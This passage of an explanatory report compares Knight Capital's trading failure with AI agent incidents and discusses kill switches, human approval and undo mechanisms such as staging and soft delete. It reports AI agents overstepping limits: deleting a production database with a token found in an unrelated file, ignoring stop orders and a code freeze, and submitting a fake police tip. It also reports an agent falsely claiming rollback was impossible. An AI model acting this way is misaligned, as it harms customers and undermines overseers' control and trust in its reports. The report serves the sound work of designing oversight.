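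By the same arithmetic, a control that needlessly shut Knight down for five minutes every trading day would have taken about 30 years to cost the firm as much in revenue as it lost on 1 August. But no firm would tolerate that for 30 years. Staff would raise the control's threshold or turn it off, which is the more serious harm from false alarms. Citigroup raised the threshold on its price control from 5% to 15% because volatile markets would otherwise have kept triggering it.

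The single-stock circuit breakers of 2010 had a similar problem. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee found several cases where one mistaken trade had stopped all trading in a stock for five minutes, even though buyers and sellers were available at normal prices. It recommended adding price bands to the pauses, so that trading in a stock would stop only if nobody offered to trade inside the band within a short time.

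### What a safe stopped state requires

In a safe stopped state, the harm has stopped growing or is growing slowly enough for people to deal with. A train stopped on the track is usually safe, while an aircraft that stops in mid-air is not. A trading firm is somewhere in between, because its software makes no new mistakes once it stops, but the shares the firm already owns keep changing in price. In the earlier formula, stopping lowers the rate of harm $r$, which gives the firm more time before its losses exceed what it can bear.

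To stop trading completely, a firm must block new orders and cancel those already waiting at exchanges, which may otherwise execute after everyone thinks the system is off. Suspending orders is only a partial answer. At Citigroup, the usual monitoring team had the authority to release suspended orders back to the market, so one bad decision could have resumed $163 billion of mistaken sales.

The stop also has to reach every connected system. In March 2020 CME had no direct feed of the stock market's halt messages. Its staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call, roughly a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

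After a stop, people need to know what they own. When Nasdaq's systems failed during Facebook's stock market debut in May 2012, some investors could not find out whether their orders had gone through, and some sent them again several times. The Chicago Fed reports that UBS is said to have lost more than $350 million as a result, not far short of Knight's loss three months later. A firm that stops without a reliable record of its trades can easily make the same mistake when it tries to hedge or restart. Drop copies from the exchange would give it that record.

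Restarting needs as much preparation as stopping. The best evidence that rehearsal helps comes from the exchanges, which test the market-wide halt four times a year. In 2019, while preparing their first test of reopening the morning after a 20% fall, they found that the main exchanges had different plans. They also found that one of the systems that publish share prices would have rejected some official closing prices during such a halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the four real halts, none of which followed a 20% fall.

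All the stocks in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The fourth restart was the quickest, which the Working Group put down partly to practice and partly to the halt coming at midday, when every stock had already been trading for hours. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its share index futures five minutes before the stock market, so that traders have a recent price to go by when shares start trading again.

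## How do AI agents' errors differ from Knight's?

Knight's router repeated one small mistake about 4 million times. Several of the best-documented errors by AI agents were single actions that did, or could have done, serious harm. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database with one command. The founder raised the alarm within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete.

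### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account on the company's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree about the command but differ on the backups and on how far PocketOS could have limited the agent's access.

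#### The founder's account

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. The agent found that a key or password was not the one the system expected, and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. To do that, it needed a token, a kind of password, for the API that programs use to give Railway commands. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data.

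The agent needed only one command, and the API did not require confirmation. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on. Crane puts the time at nine seconds but does not explain what those seconds cover.

The backups seemed to be gone too. According to Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

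#### The provider's account

Abdelwahab confirms that the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine, and that Railway's API treated the request like one from any other program. Railway waited 48 hours before destroying a volume deleted from its dashboard, the web page for human users, and the user could cancel the deletion in that time. When a program deleted a volume through the API, Railway deleted the data immediately and the program had no way to undo it.

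Abdelwahab attributes the difference to how customers had always used the API. It ran commands from programs that identified themselves, and companies built automatic deployment scripts that relied on this. That was reasonable for scripts, because someone had written the commands beforehand and probably tested them. The dashboard's delay protected people from a careless click. An agent uses the API as a script does, but it makes up its commands as it goes, so it needs the delay at least as much as a person does.

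Railway also had more backups than Crane could see. Customers can schedule their own, and Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. The deletion through the API also removed the backups' entries from the dashboard, which made them look unavailable, so Crane reasonably but wrongly concluded that the data was lost. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab does not say why the answer took so long or which copy Railway used, though the off-site backups seem most likely. Railway may have prepared for the loss of a whole data centre but never practised restoring one customer's volume.

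The disagreement about tokens is harder to settle. Crane claims that every Railway token gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. But he concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Most of the limits he lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. PocketOS could have kept the token out of other projects, but it may not have been able to let the token change domains without also letting it delete volumes.

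#### What Railway changed

Railway now applies the same 48-hour soft delete to volumes deleted through the API as to those deleted through the dashboard, according to its *Changelog #0288*. The company also delays deleting backups and plans to make each token's scope clearer. Crane took ten minutes to raise the alarm, so a 48-hour window would have been nearly 300 times as long as that step required.

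Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is probably true of deleted volumes, but an agent that can log in to a database can also erase its records, and a delay on deleting the volume would not restore them. He also recommends that agents connect through a Railway service with a fixed set of tools, which he claims makes it impossible for them to go rogue. The agent at PocketOS instead found a token and called the API directly, and another agent with such a token could do the same.

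### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin had lost a production database to an agent and recovered it with much less trouble. Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. It deleted the database anyway, while changes were supposed to be frozen.

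It then told him, falsely, that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that covered database changes, and that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. Vanlightly, an engineer who has written about recovering from agents' mistakes, notes that Lemkin eventually ignored the advice and tried the rollback, which worked. Lemkin announced this in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, dated 18 July 2025, the same day as his post about the deletion.

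Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most useful change, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. PocketOS had separate environments too, but the agent found a token that worked in both.

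### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. In an automated test, the model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a police site that asks the public for information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the site's form as someone who had seen a person "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description.

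Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but had not told it to leave forms alone. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content for its task. That may well be right, but an example submitted through the police form would look the same as a witness statement.

The police site's spam filter caught the tip, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, during a review of old test records. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the review had begun in July with cybersecurity tests and left the supposedly lower-risk ones until last. Anthropic shut down the test process the day it found the tip but did not tell the police until 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times'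 *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Those last nine days matter because Anthropic could stop its own test, but only the police could deal with a tip in their records. If a detective had been following it up, the investigation would have gone on for nine days after Anthropic knew the tip was false.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and several similar cases as minimal. The tip's impact was minimal, but that depended on the spam filter and the police department's review process, since nothing Anthropic had built kept the tip from reaching a detective.

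| Case | Wrong action | Time until someone noticed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | More than 4 million trades | Minutes | A shutdown after about 45 minutes |
| Replit, 2025 | Deletion of a database | Unclear | A rollback that the agent had called impossible |
| PocketOS, 2026 | One command | Ten minutes at most | Backups the customer could not see |
| Police tip, 2026 | One form | 72 days | The recipient's spam filter |

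### What changes when one action does the harm

The formula $W = B/r$ assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate $r$ until it reaches $B$, the most the organisation can bear. A deletion does most of its direct harm immediately. Call that harm $D$, and let $U$ be the time during which someone can still reverse the action. If $D$ is larger than $B$, then

$$W = U$$

The window now depends on how long the data survives somewhere and whether anyone can find it in time, rather than on how fast the software acts. Railway's API was supposed to make $U$ zero, and $U$ was longer only because backups survived.

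This also shows why a limit on the rate or number of actions cannot protect a database. If a control lets through $k$ actions before it steps in, and each does harm $h$, the loss before the control acts is

$$k \times h$$

Knight lost about $115 per trade. A control that stopped the router after 1,000 trades would have limited the loss to roughly $115,000, and one that stopped it after 10,000 would have limited it to about $1.15 million. At PocketOS, the agent's first action deleted everything, so a control that stopped the agent after $k$ actions would have been too late even with $k = 1$.

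The harm from a deletion can still grow afterwards. On Friday afternoon few people had missed the lost bookings, but by Saturday morning customers were standing at rental counters. Railway recovered the data, but too late for the weekend's business. A faster recovery would have saved the rental firms a lot of work, even though nobody could have stopped the deletion.

A single action is also harder to notice unless it breaks something. The New York Stock Exchange could see Knight's fault in its trading volume within minutes. PocketOS had no unusual volume to check, but its customers could hardly overlook a missing database. The police tip broke nothing and looked like any other completed task in Anthropic's test records, so it was unlikely to set off an alarm. Errors of this kind may be the hardest to detect, because the harm falls on someone outside the organisation whose agent caused it.

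#### Authorised actions

Railway's API carried out the command because the token was valid. Exchanges similarly accepted Knight's orders because each was valid and came from a registered broker. But Knight could have discovered its error, without knowing the cause, by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

For a single deletion, it is useful to compare the command with the agent's task. An agent working in the staging environment has no reason to delete a production volume. Railway could not have made that comparison, because the request that Crane published contains only a token and the volume's ID. A token limited to the staging environment would have supplied some of the missing information. If the volume belonged only to production, the command would have failed without anyone having to judge what the agent was trying to do.

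#### Improvised repairs

Knight's staff, not its router, decided on the rollback that made matters worse. At PocketOS, the agent came up with the repair and carried it out. The original problem was a mismatched credential in a test environment, which could have waited until Monday.

Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the term covers cases where the model cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic applies the term to most of the incidents in its October report. The term also describes the PocketOS deletion well, although that was not one of those incidents. It fits the police tip less well, because no restriction blocked the model.

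Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. Knight's staff are a counterexample, since they kept trying to repair a system that was losing about $10 million a minute. The difference in speed is easier to defend, because Knight's staff had time during the 45 minutes to reconsider, even if they did not use it well. The PocketOS agent finished its repair before anyone knew there was a problem.

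#### Unreliable explanations

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. According to its reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules against destructive actions. Crane treats this as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* is more cautious, because part of the story comes from the chatbot's description of events.

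The caution is justified because a language model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what caused the action. The guess about staging is worth checking, since it would explain why an agent deleted a live database while fixing a test system. But the command itself, which both Crane and Railway published, is stronger evidence.

The agent's false claim at Replit was more dangerous because it concerned the repair. If Lemkin had accepted that rollback was impossible, he might have given up on data he could still restore. A wrong explanation can lengthen the diagnosis, but a wrong statement about what is recoverable can end the recovery. Ordinary software can mislead people in the same way. Railway's dashboard showed no backups, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy while newer data still existed.

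### What the cases have in common

Knight and PocketOS both had old, forgotten ways of doing something that were harmless until something new used them. Knight had left Power Peg on its servers for nine years after it stopped using it, and then a reused flag activated it. At PocketOS, an agent searching for credentials used a token from an unrelated file and what Abdelwahab calls a "legacy" Railway route for deleting volumes, which lacked the dashboard's protection.

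In most of these cases, people also had information that might have helped, but nobody used it in time. Knight's staff did not read the 97 emails about Power Peg. Railway's documentation included a warning about backups, and Replit's described its rollback. Anthropic had a record of the police tip from the night the model sent it, but nobody read it for ten weeks. During that time, Anthropic's agents made further mistakes with forms. According to press reports that Novaknown cites, they submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, 19 of them in August. An earlier review of the July tests might have prevented some of those. The State Department did not process any of them.

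The closest parallel is that in both cases limits existed but could not block the system's actions. Knight's 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected it to the router. PocketOS had given its agent written rules, and Cursor had added its own, including one against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. Crane writes that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". This is less surprising given that both were text the model was supposed to follow, and neither could block a command at Railway. Crane also cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

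Anthropic had a similar problem in a test where it told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times the model submitted the form, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page". That instruction works only if the agent can tell which step is last. A test environment that blocked outgoing forms would have prevented the submissions whether or not the agent could tell. After discovering these incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

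### Which of Knight's remedies carry over?

Caps on repeated actions carry over well to AI agents when the error is repetitive. A limit on deletions per minute would help against an agent that deletes one email after another, as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, did in one user's inbox. A limit of one submission per form could have blocked most of the 20 visa applications. That limit would have to count all the agents' submissions together, just as a broker has to add up its orders across exchanges, because 20 agents with a limit of one each could still submit 20 forms.

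Limits on the size of a single action could also apply to AI agents, and Citigroup's case is more relevant here than Knight's. The London trader's $444 billion order was one mistake, and hard blocks on value removed more than half of it before it reached the trading system. An API could refuse to delete a volume that a live service is using or, as Crane suggests, at least require confirmation. Such limits are harder to set for databases because, unlike orders, they have no price. A small volume may hold a company's only customer records while a large one holds test data, so the owner has to label important data beforehand.

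A kill switch would not have saved the PocketOS database, but it could still help after a destructive action by keeping an agent from attempting another repair while people work out what happened. Rate alarms are even less useful against a single deletion, because there is no pattern for them to detect.

Better models help by making such errors rarer. In one of Anthropic's tests of destructive behaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25% of the time and the later Mythos Preview 0.8%, according to hugobowne, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's results. That is a large improvement, but at a failure rate of 0.8% the chance of at least one failure in 100 such situations is

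$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$$

The tests are probably more tempting than everyday work, so the real rate should be lower. But companies run many agents, and a single failure can delete a database.

Crane's main proposal is a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would probably have saved PocketOS, because Crane had not asked for a deletion and would have had good reason to refuse. A confirmation is a weaker safeguard when the person expects the request. Citigroup's trader clicked through hundreds of warnings because the order looked right, and an owner who approves deletions every day could do the same.

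Knight's other problem was that its counterparties stood to lose if the exchange cancelled its trades. That problem is mostly absent when an agent deletes data. Nobody had bought PocketOS's bookings, so Railway could restore them without taking anything from anyone else. This makes a delayed deletion much easier to justify than a delayed trade. The police tip is more like Knight's trades, because it had already reached someone else and Anthropic could not take it back without that person's help.

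## Can a person stop an AI agent in time?

A person can stop an AI agent in time if the harm builds up over several minutes and the person already knows roughly what the agent is doing. Often neither is true, because agents work quickly and people use them partly to avoid following every step. The stop can also fail. In February 2026, an agent kept trying to delete its owner's emails after she repeatedly told it to stop.

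### The hardest tasks and the least practice

Operators of automated factories and power stations had a similar problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operator's job harder. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

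Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, and the output swings above and below the target. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual.

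An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who has to intervene at once must act on very little information. Knight's technology staff began looking for the problem when the router was already trading. At that morning's average rate of loss, spending 15 minutes building a picture of the system would have cost about $150 million.

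Operators could keep their understanding of the system current by watching it constantly, but people cannot do that for long. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

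When a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller can compensate for a fault until it no longer can, so the results may look acceptable until late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The PocketOS agent attempted a repair instead of reporting the problem, so the first obvious sign of trouble was a missing database.

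The paper is a short argument based on other people's experiments, and parts of it apply poorly to AI agents. Pressing a stop button, for example, takes no manual skill. But a person needs knowledge to decide when to press it and to repair the damage. A programmer who has let an agent run a database for a year may no longer remember which systems depend on the database, and would then have to find out during the emergency.

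Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. Manual shutdown is enough if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening. When failures develop somewhat faster, operators can gain time with responses they know by heart, but they need frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says the plant should not be built. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would automate it even if failures develop slowly.

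By this standard, Knight's router needed an automatic stop. Railway's API was worse because the deletion was immediate, so no response after the command, automatic or not, could have been fast enough. Bainbridge's rule implies that Railway should not have offered such a command, and the company has since added a delay.

Bainbridge also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. An agent that goes wrong once a year gives its owner only one real chance a year to practise stopping it. People can't practise for a fault nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended training them in general strategies. One such strategy for agents is to cut off access first and investigate afterwards.

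### Approving every action

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. This solves the timing problem, because nothing happens until the person answers, but it takes up that person's attention. If each of Knight's trades had taken ten seconds to check, Knight would have needed about 15,000 reviewers to keep up with its router.

A coding agent is much slower, but checking its every request is still hard to sustain. If it makes 200 requests a day and a person needs 20 seconds to read each one properly, that person spends more than an hour a day reading. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, they see one about every 50 days, after some 56 hours of reading. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.99% of the time and would have little reason to change until a harmful request arrived.

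Let $q$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $d$ the chance that a careful reader catches it, $H$ the harm it would do and $c$ the cost of reading it. Reading is worthwhile if

$$q\,d\,H > c$$

If the reader's time costs $90 an hour, 20 seconds cost 50 cents. With $q$ at one in 10,000 and $d$ at one half, reading pays only if a harmful request would do more than $10,000 of damage. Deleting a live database could easily do that much damage, but editing a draft would not. So it makes sense to ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that could do serious and lasting harm. The service that holds the data should decide which actions need approval, because the agent may be wrong about what it is about to do, as the PocketOS agent apparently was.

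People can also approve requests without reading them, much as Citigroup's London trader clicked past hundreds of warnings. That was a single incident, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Careful review, on the other hand, duplicates work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer's help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Similarly, a programmer who independently works out whether each command is right has done a good part of the agent's job.

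A common suggestion for keeping monitors alert is to give them more to find. Bainbridge warned against staging extra computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. That objection seems weaker when people are approving an AI agent's actions, because they usually trust the agent too much. An occasional fake request to delete something important would at least show which people read the requests before approving them.

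In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, concluded that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". The speech covered agents that shop as well as agents that trade. An agent told to book a holiday might make a dozen purchases, and Breeden asked how people can securely authorise several transactions at once. One answer is for the user to approve a budget and a purpose at the start. The user then makes one decision instead of a dozen, and the budget serves as an exposure limit.

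### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue is an alignment director at Meta AI, where she works on making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026 she was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work around the clock, and had connected it to her email. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) summarises her account. The agent tried to delete emails although she had told it to get her approval first. She repeatedly ordered it to stop, without success. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini," she said, referring to the computer the agent was running on, where she finally shut it down.

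Yue said this happened because the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context. An agent working through a large inbox fills its context with emails, commands and results. When space runs short, the software replaces the older material with a summary. If the summary leaves out "ask me first", the model has no other record of the instruction and continues as if the user had never given it.

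This accounts for the missing approval step, but not for the failed stop commands, which were new. Why they failed is unclear. Some agent software delivers a new message only after the agent has finished its current series of steps, so the commands may have arrived too late. The model may also have received them and carried on anyway, as Cursor's agent did when a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

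In either case the stop command was more text for the model to process, so it could work only if the software delivered it promptly and the model interpreted it correctly and acted on it. Shutting down the program requires none of this, because the operating system ends the process regardless of what the model has read.

The approval instruction had the same weakness, and a better summary would have only partly fixed it. Compaction could not have removed the rule if the software had kept it outside the context and blocked every deletion until Yue clicked a button.

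### Stops outside the agent

Yue's shutdown worked because she could get to the computer. If an agent deletes one email a second, an owner who needs a minute to reach the machine loses 60 emails, and an owner an hour away loses 3,600. A remote off switch would help if it stopped the program directly instead of sending the agent another message.

Shutting down the program may leave some of its work running. A mail server will usually finish a request it has already accepted, and programs the agent has started elsewhere may continue. It is safer to cancel the agent's access at the service as well, so that the mail server refuses further requests. The Industry Working Group wanted exchanges to disconnect a broker in a similar way, without relying on the broker's software.

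Cancelling access works only if the owner knows which access the agent has. At PocketOS, cancelling only the credentials meant for the agent would not have disabled the token it had found. The owner needs to be able to cancel every token at once, which is crude but does not require guessing which ones the agent has.

Payment networks could provide a similar stop for agents that spend money. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests that cutting off an agent's access to systems such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". Because a few networks handle many payments, a handful of organisations could enforce such a ban. Even an imperfect ban could work if it caused enough trouble to discourage unwanted behaviour. People would keep access to their own money.

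The post goes too far in claiming that AI systems without financial access cannot act "at a meaningful scale". Neither the PocketOS deletion nor the false police tip involved a payment. A payment network also has to detect that it is dealing with an agent. An agent that pays with its owner's card looks like the owner, which may be why the post lists mandatory registration among its possible rules.

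### What regulators have proposed

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) argued that trading algorithms built on neural networks need both internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. He argued that training cannot make these algorithms fully safe because they may still behave unpredictably or fail to adapt when the market changes suddenly.

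One of Hall's examples shows why a person with a kill switch is not enough. Researchers made changes to a picture of a panda that were too small for people to see, and a neural network classified it as a gibbon. A tiny change in prices might flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. A supervisor would find it extremely hard to tell whether the model had made an error or had found real information in the prices. Supervisors who cannot tell are likely to wait, as Knight's staff did, while a limit on losses stops the model in either case.

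Limits alone are not enough either, because the people who set them cannot foresee every fault. For instance, a position limit may not stop a program that keeps buying and selling the same shares at a loss, but a person might notice that its trades make no sense.

Hall also described how markets lose their human traders. Early in his career, he would set up several possible trades before the release of economic figures, then rush to execute the one that fitted the news. No sensible person now expects to make money that way, because computers are faster. Hall expects that if AI traders outperform people, money will move to them and the people will leave. This is the loss of practice Bainbridge described, across a whole market. If the AI traders then had to stop, few people might have the skill or the money to replace them.

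If many agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could make a crisis worse even though each stays within its own firm's limits. In her speech, Breeden asked whether markets need new safeguards, such as a market-wide kill switch, in case faulty AI models set off a crash, but she did not answer the question. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. There is probably some time for this research, since trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks, though Breeden warned that this could change quickly.

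Three months later, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for a kill switch.

A new market-wide switch seems harder to justify than better stops inside firms. Circuit breakers already pause trading after a large fall, whether people or software caused it. A special switch for AI could in theory stop the faulty agents and let everyone else trade, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents, and some of those agents might be the main buyers in a falling market. The switch is easier to justify in markets that have no circuit breakers.

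Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech that the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Collusion would be especially hard to stop automatically, because agents that keep prices high make steady profits and so would not reach a loss limit, and each of their orders could look normal.

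US regulators are at an earlier stage. The CFTC, the futures regulator, scheduled a public forum for 28 October 2026, with one session on whether and how its rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for someone. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the agenda proposed no new rule. A month later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control agents, individually or in groups.

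### Who stops the agent and who restarts it

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Breeden doubts that a person can approve every action, while Hall wants a person to be able to stop the system, which is a much smaller job. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and oversight need not mean approving each step. A firm could meet all three demands by dividing up the steps of a recovery:

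| Step | Who or what does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | People set the limits and choose who may change them | Before the agent starts |
| Detect | Software | All the time |
| Stop | Software at the limit, or any person who sees a problem sooner | At once |
| Diagnose | People | After the stop |
| Repair and restart | People with the authority to do so | After the diagnosis |

The human stop is still useful, because a person may see a problem before the agent reaches its limit. Suppose an agent does harm at a rate $r$, a limit stops it once the harm reaches $L$, and a person would stop it after a time $t$. The harm is then

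$$\min(r\,t,\ L)$$

A person reduces the loss only by stopping the agent before it reaches its loss limit, which requires $t$ to be shorter than $L/r$. If an agent wastes $10 a minute and has a limit of $1,000, the limit stops it after 100 minutes, so an owner who notices and stops it after 20 minutes saves $800. With a system as fast as Knight's router, a sensible limit would almost certainly take effect before anyone could react.

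An agent should be easy to stop and hard to restart. A needless stop usually costs little, as the figures for Knight showed, while a mistaken restart lets the harm continue. A junior employee could therefore be allowed to stop the agent, but only someone senior who has seen the diagnosis should be able to restart it or raise its limit. Citigroup's usual monitoring team could release suspended orders, which is the more dangerous of the two powers.

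The restart is also when human judgement is most useful. Once the agent has stopped, the person can take the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators needed to understand the plant, though there may still be pressure to hurry if customers are waiting. Breeden suggested that one bank might take over another's basic functions during a disruption caused by a cyberattack, as a Ukrainian programme called Power Banking has planned for since 2022. A similar arrangement for banks that rely on agents would make stopping an agent less disruptive, so staff would have less reason to hesitate.

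According to 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*, a Chinese news report, Breeden said after her speech that a human must take responsibility for the model. Hall also holds managers responsible if they choose a complex model over a simpler one and the difference between them causes a problem. This is fair as long as the manager has real control. Bainbridge described monitoring as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to practise the skills the job requires. A manager can reasonably answer for an agent's limits, because there is time to think about them, but hardly for each of a thousand actions a second.

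Firms also need to test whether they can stop an agent. In the same discussion, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. If that comparison holds, an agent that obeys a typed "stop" in a test may not obey it in an emergency, and its reply that it has stopped proves little. A better test is to cancel the agent's access while it is working, then check at the mail server, bank or database that no further requests get through.

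## How can an agent's actions stay undoable until someone notices?

An agent's actions stay undoable if other software delays them or keeps a copy of whatever they changed. Engineers do this mainly through staging, soft delete, rollback and compensation. These methods work well for files and databases but badly for messages and payments. They also work only for a limited time, so they don't help if people notice the error after that time has passed.

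### Delaying or staging an action

A delay puts a waiting period between the agent's request and its effect, as Gmail does with a sent email, and the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it. With staging, the software prepares the action but doesn't carry it out until a person or an automatic check approves it. A delay takes up nobody's attention when all is well, but it gives no protection if nobody looks in time. Staging still protects in that case, but it holds up the work.

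Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, lets customers stage changes. Abdelwahab explains that they can collect several changes, such as adding a service and removing a database, review them together and discard any they don't want. The remaining changes take effect only when the customer deploys them.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, applied staging to an agent's whole task:

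1. The agent edits a private copy of its files, so the real ones stay as they were.
2. Messages and other requests to outside services wait in an outbox.
3. When the agent has finished, the system checks the task as a whole, including where the information in each message came from.
4. If the task passes, the system updates the real files and sends the messages. If it fails, the system discards both.

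The check covers the whole task because routine steps can add up to harm. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message could reveal the key. When Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks without protection, the forbidden action went through every time. Safeguards modelled on existing tools stopped it in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. Cordon's advantage would probably be smaller for an error like the PocketOS deletion, where checking a single command would have been enough.

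Staging works poorly when an agent needs the result of an action before it can continue. For example, an agent cannot read the reply to an email still in the outbox, so it must either send the email or stop the task. Once a message is sent, Cordon can only record it for later compensation.

### Soft delete

When an agent deletes a record under soft delete, the system hides the record and notes the time. Anyone with permission can restore it until the undo period ends, when a cleanup program destroys it. Railway's 48-hour undo period covers whole projects and the volumes that hold databases.

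Soft delete protects only against deletion. If an agent overwrites every customer's phone number with a blank, no records have been deleted, so the numbers can be recovered only if the system also keeps old versions. The agent must also lack permission to destroy data before the recovery window ends. Otherwise, an agent trying to free disk space may delete a folder, see that this freed no space, and empty the bin as well.

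### Rollback to a saved state

Rollback can also reverse overwriting. The system saves a snapshot before the agent starts work and restores it if something goes wrong. The parts of the snapshot have to match. If the system saves the files at noon and a running program's memory a minute later, the memory may refer to files that the snapshot lacks.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets current commands finish, freezes the agent's workspace, and then saves its files and running programs together. To keep overhead low, it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In tests on system and database administration, it increased task time by 1% to 3%.

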